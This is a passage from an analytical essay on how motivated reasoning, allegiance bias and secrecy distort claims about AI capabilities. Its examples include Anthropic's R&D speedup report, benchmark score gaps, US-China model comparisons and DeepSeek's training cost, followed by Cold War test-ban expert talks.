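On this account, evidence limits the bias without removing it. The director could get from 60 to 35 because the test had real flaws, but she could not have persuaded herself that the model completed only five tasks. Less precise questions leave more room for this kind of reasoning, so "how far ahead is your country?" leaves much more than "how many of these 100 tasks did the model complete?"

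Kunda also reviewed experiments on people who had no preferred answer and were trying only to be accurate. Those who expected to have to justify their judgements to others thought more carefully and made several common errors less often, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. They also sometimes gave more weight to irrelevant details. The benefit may be smaller for a scientist who, unlike these volunteers, has a national stake in the answer.

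It is hard to prove that a wish caused a particular error. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains that people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. If the director's earlier models had often scored well because of leaked questions, she would have had good reason to distrust the new result, whatever she hoped. One experiment described in the paper tried to separate the effects of beliefs and wishes. Participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of an invented study, some without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes affected their judgements.

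Scholars also disagree about whether it is irrational to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that the answer may matter little in practice, since people who interpret the same evidence differently will struggle to agree either way. Two delegations to a joint inquiry would have this difficulty even if every member reasoned sensibly from past experience.

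### Experts who score for their own side

Courts in many countries hear from experts hired by one side. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this affects their judgement. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from case files, and deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

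Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts first received free training in two standard scoring methods. About three weeks later, each spent some 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. They then scored the files, and only four guessed that the case was fictional. On a widely used checklist for psychopathy, where 30 is the usual threshold for concern, those who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on average. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 per cent.

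The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which is big for such a brief encounter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that some experts were not biased. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether an expert shaded them knowingly. But when the researchers later sent the participants their results, most still thought the risk lay with other kinds of people. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

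Bias also shows up in real cases. *The Use of Psychopathy Assessments in Canadian Case Law* (Larsen, Ades and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,315 court cases from 1980 to 2023 and found that the prosecution's experts gave scores 1.08 standard deviations higher on the same checklist. Part of that gap may exist because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. Murrie and his colleagues ruled this out by assigning experts to sides at random. Governments don't pick their delegates at random, so a joint inquiry has to expect both delegates who leaned towards their country's position before they were chosen and delegates who drift towards it afterwards.

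### Bargainers who read the same file

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) examines how such bias affects negotiations. Autor (2006) describes the experiment in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 over a collision, and each knew the other had read them. Each guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral person would consider fair. They then had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement, with small sums of real money at stake. Delay added legal costs. If they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and they paid a larger charge.

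The only thing the researchers varied was when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and written down their guesses. Those who knew their side from the start interpreted the case in their own favour and settled less often.

Fearon deliberately left this cause of failed bargaining out of his theory. These bargainers had the same information and knew it, so sharing information would not have helped them.

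The effect may be smaller than it first appeared, though its direction is better established than its size. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role before reading. But the difference was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured the conclusion that there was no effect. They still consider the replication successful, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for all of the difference they found.

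*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment with the same case, which suggests how much bias can hinder agreement. Its 49 pairs of business students all knew their roles before reading the case. In the ordinary version, students playing the motorcyclist expected the judge to award about $22,000 more than those playing the driver did, and 65 per cent of pairs settled. Other pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own side's argument before they negotiated. Their expectations differed by less than $5,000, and 96 per cent settled. In earlier research, warning people about the bias had not worked, because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves.

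Even listing weaknesses may not work everywhere. In Sauerland and colleagues' *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions* (2020), students acted as expert witnesses in a child abuse case after reading a letter from the prosecution or the defence. They favoured the side that had appointed them, and asking them to consider arguments for and against the accusation did not remove the bias.

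### Whether expertise protects

These experiments offer little evidence that training makes scientists less prone to such bias. Experience and specialism made no difference to the bias in Murrie's forensic experts. Stark and Milyavsky, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, note that lawyers and law students alike tend to make self-serving judgements of fairness once they represent someone. Dan Kahan, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says some studies have found that expert scientists at least sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion.

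*The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (2023) had a more hopeful result. Its participants, 205 law and criminology students in Belgium and the Netherlands, showed no bias towards the side that had appointed them. None of them were experts, so the result can't show that expertise protects people from bias. The researchers suggest that students may feel less loyalty to a side in countries where judges lead the search for facts. But the way the experiment ran might also explain the result. It was online, nearly half of those who started dropped out, and many participants had not registered who was supposed to have hired them. Sauerland's students, who read much the same letters and case file, did show the bias.

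The scoring method seems to matter more than the person using it. According to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*, Murrie's experts were less biased on the second instrument, which is more structured and requires less personal judgement. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises research by McAuliff and Arter which suggests that experts are more likely to favour their own side when the evidence is poor. Both results fit Kunda's theory, because loose methods and weak evidence make it easier for people to justify the answer they want.

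The participants in these experiments were not AI researchers, and they had been loyal to their client for only a few hours. National feeling, a career and a worried employer could plausibly have a stronger effect. But people can also misjudge for reasons other than a stake in the answer. The CIA had no missile force to fund, yet it also greatly overestimated Soviet missiles.

### States that are wrong about themselves

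The policy adviser may be ignorant because his laboratory keeps departments apart, in which case he may at least know that he hasn't seen everything and can tell the inquiry so. But if his colleagues send him false reports, he will think he has the full picture. The Iraqi scientists who faked weapons research for Saddam Hussein deceived him in this way. Some of the Soviet scientists who defended the official account of the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk may also have been misled by false reports.

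*War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021), a preliminary paper, shows how such reports can lead to war even when the leader knows that his sources are biased. Suppose two states are bargaining over a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The first state would win a war 80, 50 or 0 per cent of the time, depending on whether its strength is high, medium or low. Its intelligence agency and its rival know its strength, but its leader does not. If he did, he could demand 90, 60 or 10 respectively, the most the rival would concede. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy Davis's conditions.

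The agency is keener on war than the leader and values a victory at 150. If the state's strength is medium, an honest report leads to a peaceful settlement worth 60. If the agency reports "high" instead, the leader demands 90, the rival refuses, and the two states fight a war worth 65 to the agency (half of 150, less the cost of 10). So the agency reports "high" whether the state's strength is high or medium. It admits to low strength because it doesn't want a war that the state would certainly lose.

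The leader understands all this, so when he hears "high", he thinks high and medium strength equally likely. He can safely demand 60. If he demands 90, the rival will accept half the time, and otherwise they will fight a war worth 40 to him. Demanding 90 gets him 65 on average, so he does it, and half the time he ends up in a war that an honest agency would have prevented. If the agency wanted what he wants, it would tell him the truth and there would be no war.

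Davis admits that a rival would rarely know more about a state than its own leader does, but assumes this to show that ignorance of one's own side is enough to cause a war. The assumption is more plausible for released AI models. A foreign laboratory that has tested a model for a month could easily know more about it than a minister in the country that built it who has read only the developer's summary. To win a subsidy, the developer's executives might call the model "world-leading" whether it was excellent or merely good, and the minister's delegates would repeat this in good faith. An inquiry can get round the problem by asking for the test records behind a summary and for someone who was present at the tests.

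Sometimes no one in the country knows what a model can do. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model's capabilities are not obvious once training ends, and that developers often discover new ones only through further testing. A developer can therefore give an honest figure that later proves too low, and better-placed colleagues could not have corrected it.

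### What scientists may not say

The tester's difficulty is common in both countries. Americans with security clearances sign an agreement to protect classified information, which still binds them after they leave the job, and they generally have to report foreign travel. Export rules also apply to much unclassified work. An American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen may need a licence, even if both are in California. Published research is generally exempt, so a professor can discuss her own papers. A test score alone is unlikely to count as controlled technology, but an explanation of how engineers achieved it might. Company contracts can cover the score too.

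China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires people in secret posts to get approval before going abroad and limits their travel for a time after they leave those posts. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised, but not ordered, leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information or be detained. A meeting in Shanghai may therefore draw Chinese participants who would not come to San Francisco.

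How much a confidentiality rule distorts an inquiry depends on how officials and companies apply it. If a laboratory withholds every unreleased score, listeners can't infer anything about the model from its tester's silence. If it clears scores one at a time, it can release only those that suit it, and the tester will then give a false impression even if everything he says is true. Before the discussion starts, an inquiry could ask both delegations to list the subjects they can't discuss and to say whether anyone chose which results they could bring.

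## What AI developers have said about their own side, and what tests showed

To show that someone has misstated a capability, an investigator must compare the claim with the evidence the speaker had at the time. Recent AI claims are usually public, but the speaker's evidence hardly ever is. Without that comparison, misstatement is only a possibility, and only if the claim leaves out something important or conflicts with outside tests. If the only ground for suspicion is that the speaker had something to gain, a charge of misstatement is unsupported.

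### A public report and its private version

Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 report on the risks of its models that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company had reasons both to understate and to overstate the speedup. A low figure kept it further from its early-warning threshold for automated research. A high figure might have impressed investors, and would have supported the argument its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September that the industry should slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

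*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

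The public sentence matched the company's best guess but left out its uncertainty. Readers could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, which it privately thought plausible. This was a mild understatement, though nothing shows that anyone meant to mislead. The uncertainty mattered because of the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

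METR also made its own estimate, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, but did not test the unreleased models themselves. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team settled on "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

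The August claim and METR's October figure measure different things, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the company's recent progress with its past progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. The case for understatement therefore depends more on what the private report said in August than on what METR measured in October.

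Employees' own estimates were much higher than either figure. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run. It had made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. A foreign scientist who met one of these employees might therefore hear a large overstatement, even though the company's official report had slightly understated the same thing.

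Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and METR could say where a redaction mattered, so the redactions are not themselves a misstatement. But readers have to trust METR, which has interests of its own. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

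### Developers' scores and independent scores

Anyone can rerun a benchmark on a released model, so published scores allow a much broader check. In *Close, But How Close?*, Donahue (2026) compared 194 scores that developers had reported for their own models with independent scores for the same models on the same benchmarks. The developers' scores averaged 5.0 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55).

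The difference between American and Chinese developers was not statistically significant. The project's home page, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), gives a p-value of 0.29, while Donahue's description of the project gives 0.13. A value of 0.29 means that if developers in both countries inflated their scores equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large 29 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5 per cent.

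Developers want high scores because customers and investors read them, but a gap of five points can arise without anyone inventing a number. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test every time it tries. A developer who allows two tries, and counts a problem as solved if either works, will report 84 per cent. Developers may also give a model more time to think, supply better tools or adjust the instructions to suit it, whereas independent testers usually treat every model alike. The developer's figure may be the better guide to what a skilled user can get out of the model. Developers may have overstated their results in many of these cases, particularly where they ran a test several times and published only the best result, but the averages can't show whether any particular result was overstated.

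They also do not show that the two countries' developers are equally honest. If the 194 pairs were split evenly between the countries, the reported interval implies a margin of error of about three points either way on the difference between the countries, so a real difference of two points could easily go unnoticed. Only 15 benchmarks had enough independent results to compare. Above all, the comparison covers claims that anyone can check, where a false figure is most likely to embarrass the developer. A country's developers might report benchmarks carefully and still mislead foreigners about systems that no outsider can test.

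The five points matter a great deal in comparisons between countries, because Donahue's estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from only 1.4 to 6.8 per cent. Comparing an American developer's own score with an independent score for a Chinese model could therefore roughly double the gap, and the opposite mistake could make it disappear.

### How far apart the two countries' models are

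Claims about which country is ahead are hard to check, partly because the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI estimates how long Chinese models took to reach each level that American models had reached. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, from ciw.news, reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and The Decoder compared CAISI's result with independent ones.

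| Measure | Period | China's distance behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, time to catch up | To December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Artificial Analysis index | February 2026 | About 6.8% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | February 2026 | About 3–5% |
| Donahue's score from independent tests only | February 2026 | About 1.4% |
| Arena votes | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |

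The percentages aren't comparable because they depend on where each scale sets its zero, which is a convention, like the zero on a thermometer. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 152.03 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released the same month, 144.60. The difference of 7.43 points is 4.9 per cent of the higher score. If Epoch AI added 100 to every score, the gap would shrink to 2.9 per cent without any change in the models. On Arena's scale, where the top scores are near 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which means that voters should prefer the leading model about 56 per cent of the time.

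Donahue thinks his own measure shows the smallest gap because it leaves out developers' inflated scores, but that can't be the whole explanation. If developers in both countries inflate their scores by the same amount, leaving those scores out lowers both sides equally and doesn't change the gap. His measure also uses a different scale and different tests, which probably explain much of the difference.

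A lag in months is easier to interpret, though it reveals little about any single task. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, but nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics could truthfully say the two countries are level.

CAISI also reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder says independent measurements showed it roughly constant, and suspects that the centre has a political agenda. The centre does have an interest in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology and administers export controls. A wide gap suggests that American products are superior and the controls are working. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, found that American models did better on performance,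 cost and security, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. But the centre could also gain from a narrow gap, which would strengthen the case for its budget and for tighter controls.

The eight-month figure is close to Epoch AI's average. Two honest evaluators can find different trends if they choose different tests. CAISI's choice of tests may be biased, but the results don't show that it is. An American inquiry member who wants Chinese colleagues to accept CAISI's figures should expect the same questions Americans would ask if a ministry in Beijing published figures for Claude or GPT.

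All these measurements also predate Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, and they cover only models that evaluators could test.

### Modesty in Beijing

On 10 January 2026 several of China's leading AI researchers publicly discussed the gap between Chinese and American AI at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of the transcript. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the developer Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua University, warned colleagues against thinking that China's freely downloadable models had overtaken America's. He said the gap "might still be widening", because American models were mostly closed. The moderator later asked how likely the world's leading AI company was to be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20 per cent and called that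 "already very optimistic".

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's principal AI researcher, answered the same question by calling the probability "quite high". He thought that China could quickly reproduce whatever others discovered, though it still needed better chip-making machines and more people willing to take risks. But Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) counted Tencent among the companies that gave the warning, and listeners abroad could easily have taken that warning for the view of the whole Chinese industry.

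Lin and Tang both had reasons to understate China's progress. Semafor cites an analyst who suggested that the speakers were trying to persuade Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, and the moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power. Lin argued that American computing power might be ten to a hundred times China's, and that his team used most of its share just to serve customers. But they also had reasons to overstate progress. Zhipu had just sold shares to the public, so Tang, its chief scientist, was telling new investors that competitors might be increasing their lead. Lin called the question "dangerous" and said a speaker at such an occasion wasn't supposed to pour cold water on everything.

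Lin's number is a forecast, so testing today's models can't show that it was too low. A country whose models are seven months behind might well have one chance in five of leading within five years. Tang's remark that the gap "might still be widening" is easier to compare with evidence, but the measurements disagree. CAISI later reported a widening gap, the independent index cited by The Decoder showed a steady one, and Caixin Global (2026) summarised Stanford's finding as a gap that had largely closed. Tang's remark was therefore reasonable, and the charge that either man understated China's capability is unsupported.

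A "closed" model is usually one that outsiders can't download but can still pay to use and test. They can't test a model that the company keeps to itself. That August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than the best one it offered and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This supports Tang's suspicion that public comparisons hide part of the American lead, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

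Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had sounded just as modest about hardware in June 2025. "The United States has exaggerated Huawei's achievements," he told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, adding that Huawei's single chips were still a generation behind. The interview appeared on the front page while American and Chinese officials were discussing technology controls in London, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. A Chinese company that wanted those controls relaxed would have been glad for the Americans to read it. Yet Ren also told the newspaper that there was "no need to worry about the chip problem". He argued that combining chips and using open-source software would let China keep up, Lim (2025) reported in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*. That would reassure readers at home, but it also gave Washington a reason to think its controls were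 either useless or too weak.

The evidence fits both halves of what Ren said. Two months earlier, Huawei had launched CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked chips, and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that it could beat Nvidia's. His firm put it at about 300 petaflops (a measure of calculating speed), against 180 for an Nvidia system with 72 chips. Huawei's system was therefore about 1.7 times as fast, but it used more than five times as many chips. Each chip did less than a third of the work of one of Nvidia's, which supports Ren's statement about the single chip.

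It is less clear whether Washington had exaggerated, because Ren didn't cite a specific statement. That same week, the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, an estimate that hardly exaggerated the threat. Nothing shows that Ren misstated Huawei's capability.

### American claims about the race

American companies more often describe the rivalry as close. An Anthropic official put the American lead at "six to nine months", which includes Epoch AI's average of seven and CAISI's estimate of eight. Amodei had given a similar figure in January 2025, when he wrote that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older.

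Anthropic has an interest in such figures because it has long urged Washington to tighten export controls. A lead of a few months makes the controls seem urgent, while a lead of several years would make them seem unnecessary and no lead would make them seem futile. Anthropic also has customers who would like to hear that its models are far ahead. But the estimate agrees with independent tests, so there is no support for the suggestion that it misstates the lead in public models. If the official was considering only public models, the true lead might be larger or smaller, depending on what each country's companies have not released.

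Other companies have also described a close race but argued for different policies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* that November that China "is going to win the AI race", then issued a statement saying China was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips to China, and Huang had argued that export controls only encouraged Chinese companies to build their own.

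OpenAI's description was fair given the evidence at the time, since DeepSeek had just released a model that competed with OpenAI's best public models. Huang's first remark was a prediction and his second was a figure of speech, but no published measurement puts the gap near zero across all tasks. He may have meant the second remark as an estimate of current Chinese models, which would make it threat inflation, but this hasn't been shown. Companies cite a narrow lead to argue both for restricting chip sales and for allowing them, so the policy a company supports doesn't show whether its claim is accurate. An inquiry could ask the company which models it compared, which tests it used, and whether it included unreleased models.

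### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The most disputed recent claim is DeepSeek's statement, in a December 2024 technical report, that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million. Leading American developers were spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on comparable models. A month later, when DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, partly because investors doubted that AI companies would need so many chips.

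DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, and it assumed a rent of $2 an hour. Anyone can check whether that many hours could have been enough. Most of them, 2.664 million, went on the main stage, in which the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token:

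6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

The main stage used 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds at 3,600 seconds an hour. Each chip had to average about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. That is about 35 per cent of an H800's theoretical maximum of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ in the number format that most developers used at the time. DeepSeek did much of the work in a less precise format that is up to twice as fast, which made that rate easier to reach.

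That efficiency is ordinary. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours on the closely related H100 chip to train Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, each of Meta's chips also performed 3.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Meta needed over ten times as many hours mainly because its model used all its parameters for every token.

The calculation also limits how wrong DeepSeek's figure could be. For this run to have cost $100 million at $2 an hour, the chips would have had to work at under 2 per cent of their maximum speed. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to rely on its report for the number of tokens. If V3 had trained on twice as much text, the chips would have had to run at about 70 per cent of their standard maximum to finish in the reported time, and the hours would look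 suspiciously low. The claim is therefore physically plausible, but the calculation can't confirm that the run happened as described.

The $5.6 million figure is plausible but can mislead, because it covers only the final training run. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, and it counts rent for chips that the company didn't rent. Buying the 2,048 chips used in the run would have cost about $61 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each, eleven times the published figure. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. An American company's annual budget includes research, salaries and hardware, so it isn't comparable with the $5.6 million.

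DeepSeek had reasons to want the low figure noticed, since it made the company's engineers look brilliant and suggested that American export controls had failed. But it also risked bringing tighter controls, which Amodei called for within days of the market's fall. The company printed the exclusion beside the number, and it was mostly journalists and investors who left it out. The evidence does not support the claim that the report itself misstated the figure, although DeepSeek did little to correct the popular version.

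In September 2025 DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. That figure again covered only one stage of training, and a reader who missed this could have mistaken it for the full cost of a leading reasoning model. The researchers also acknowledged that the company owned Nvidia A100 chips and had used them for early experiments.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained its models on answers from OpenAI's, a technique called distillation. If so, OpenAI had in effect paid for some of V3's ability. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* that their training data included web pages with text from OpenAI's models, but that they had not set out to collect it. Distillation wouldn't change the number of chip-hours, but it would make that number a poor guide to what the same model would cost a company that had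 no stronger model to learn from.

In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100 chips, which American rules barred it from buying, and had tried to use shell companies to get more. The official published no evidence, and Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s. Both had interests at stake, the US government in its export controls and Nvidia in its sales. Even if the accusation is true, DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s as it reported. An inquiry would need purchase records and access to DeepSeek's data centres to test the accusation.

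## Cold War cases in which rival scientists examined a disputed capability together

Scientists from rival states have occasionally had enough access to settle such an accusation. Between 1958 and 1989, Americans and Soviets met several times to examine questions their governments disagreed about, such as the size of an explosion or the power of a laser. Some of these inquiries changed officials' minds, and others made no difference. In one, American scientists found a false explanation plausible after hearing careful, detailed testimony.

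### An agreement that rested on one explosion

In 1958 it was unclear whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Khrushchev first dismissed the proposal as a way to delay a ban, then accepted it. From 1 July to 21 August, experts from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met in Geneva with experts from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

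The American government chose its scientists with politics in mind, although John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said they would treat the subject as purely technical and would need no political guidance. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the delegation included a physicist who opposed a test ban, another who moderately favoured one and a neutral chairman, James Fisk.

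The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own tests and wanted a ban soon, so it suited Soviet scientists if detection was easy. The Western scientists stressed how hard it was to tell a bomb from an earthquake or lightning. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, describes the Soviet delegates as relying on simplified theory and the Americans as relying on measurements. Semenov, a Soviet Nobel prizewinner, once told the meeting that the data must be wrong because they conflicted with his theories.

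Even so, data could change the Soviet position. The Soviet delegation had proposed long ranges at which listening posts could hear an explosion in the air. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges. The Soviet delegation then accepted the Western text with minor changes.

Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because only seismic waves could reveal them at a distance. To identify explosions as small as one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT), the West wanted about 650 stations and the Soviet Union 100. They settled for a system that worked well only above five kilotons. The West thought this needed 160 to 170 stations and the Soviet delegation thought 130, but the Soviet delegation eventually accepted the Western figure. It also accepted 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil and, in principle, inspections of suspicious sites.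 Scoville concluded that the Soviet Union was not planning to test in secret. Its scientists had pressed for a more sensitive network, when a government that meant to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive one.

The experts agreed that a "workable and effective" system was technically feasible. The governments accepted this as a basis for treaty talks, which opened on 31 October. But for underground tests, the experts had extrapolated from a single explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier.

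### The same data, divided by nationality

That same month the United States finished a series of tests called Hardtack II, which included seven underground explosions. Five of them produced useful seismic signals, and in January 1959 American diplomats announced that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Fisk told American officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's but that further tests might move the estimate in either direction, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The Soviet side found it hard to believe that Washington would change its position on so important a matter for purely scientific reasons, William Sweet explains in a note printed with von Hippel's article *Arms Control Physics*.

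Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, then sent their seismologists to another meeting in November 1959, which several of the same people attended. The Americans wanted to revise the 1958 estimates, but Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, treated the 1958 report as binding and the new American findings as mere "views". His colleagues objected that the American seismograph did not match the specification agreed in 1958, and the Americans replied that no existing seismograph did.

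They also disagreed about which readings to use. For a 22-kiloton explosion called Blanca, the Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out two Californian stations with very low readings, and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where he considered readings unreliable. The Soviet scientists calculated an average magnitude of 5.1. The Americans kept all the stations and got 4.8. Each side then fitted its own line to the five explosions, relating magnitude *M* to yield *Y* in kilotons:

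American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the choice between them hardly matters for explosions near that size. At one kiloton, where log *Y* is zero, they differ by 0.55. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, this difference greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. In 1958 the experts had put that number at 10,000 a year. The Americans now raised it to 25,000 and the Soviet scientists finally lowered it to 3,000, each side moving in the direction that suited its government.

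Some of the American evidence deserved more trust than this suggests. Two American physicists presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists answered that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. Fedorov attacked one of the two physicists, Albert Latter, for publishing a case against a test ban. But the other, Hans Bethe, wanted a ban, and the theory made one harder to get.

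Barth found that the scientists divided entirely by nationality, though the Americans disagreed strongly among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He found no reason in the transcripts to think that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans' terms of reference did not include an instruction to stress disagreement. Motivated reasoning would explain this pattern, but it would also arise if delegates hid their doubts from the other side. The talks ended without an agreed finding. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

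### How a missing calibration made Soviet tests look too big

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither had ratified it by the 1980s, but both said they were complying. Through most of that decade, American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

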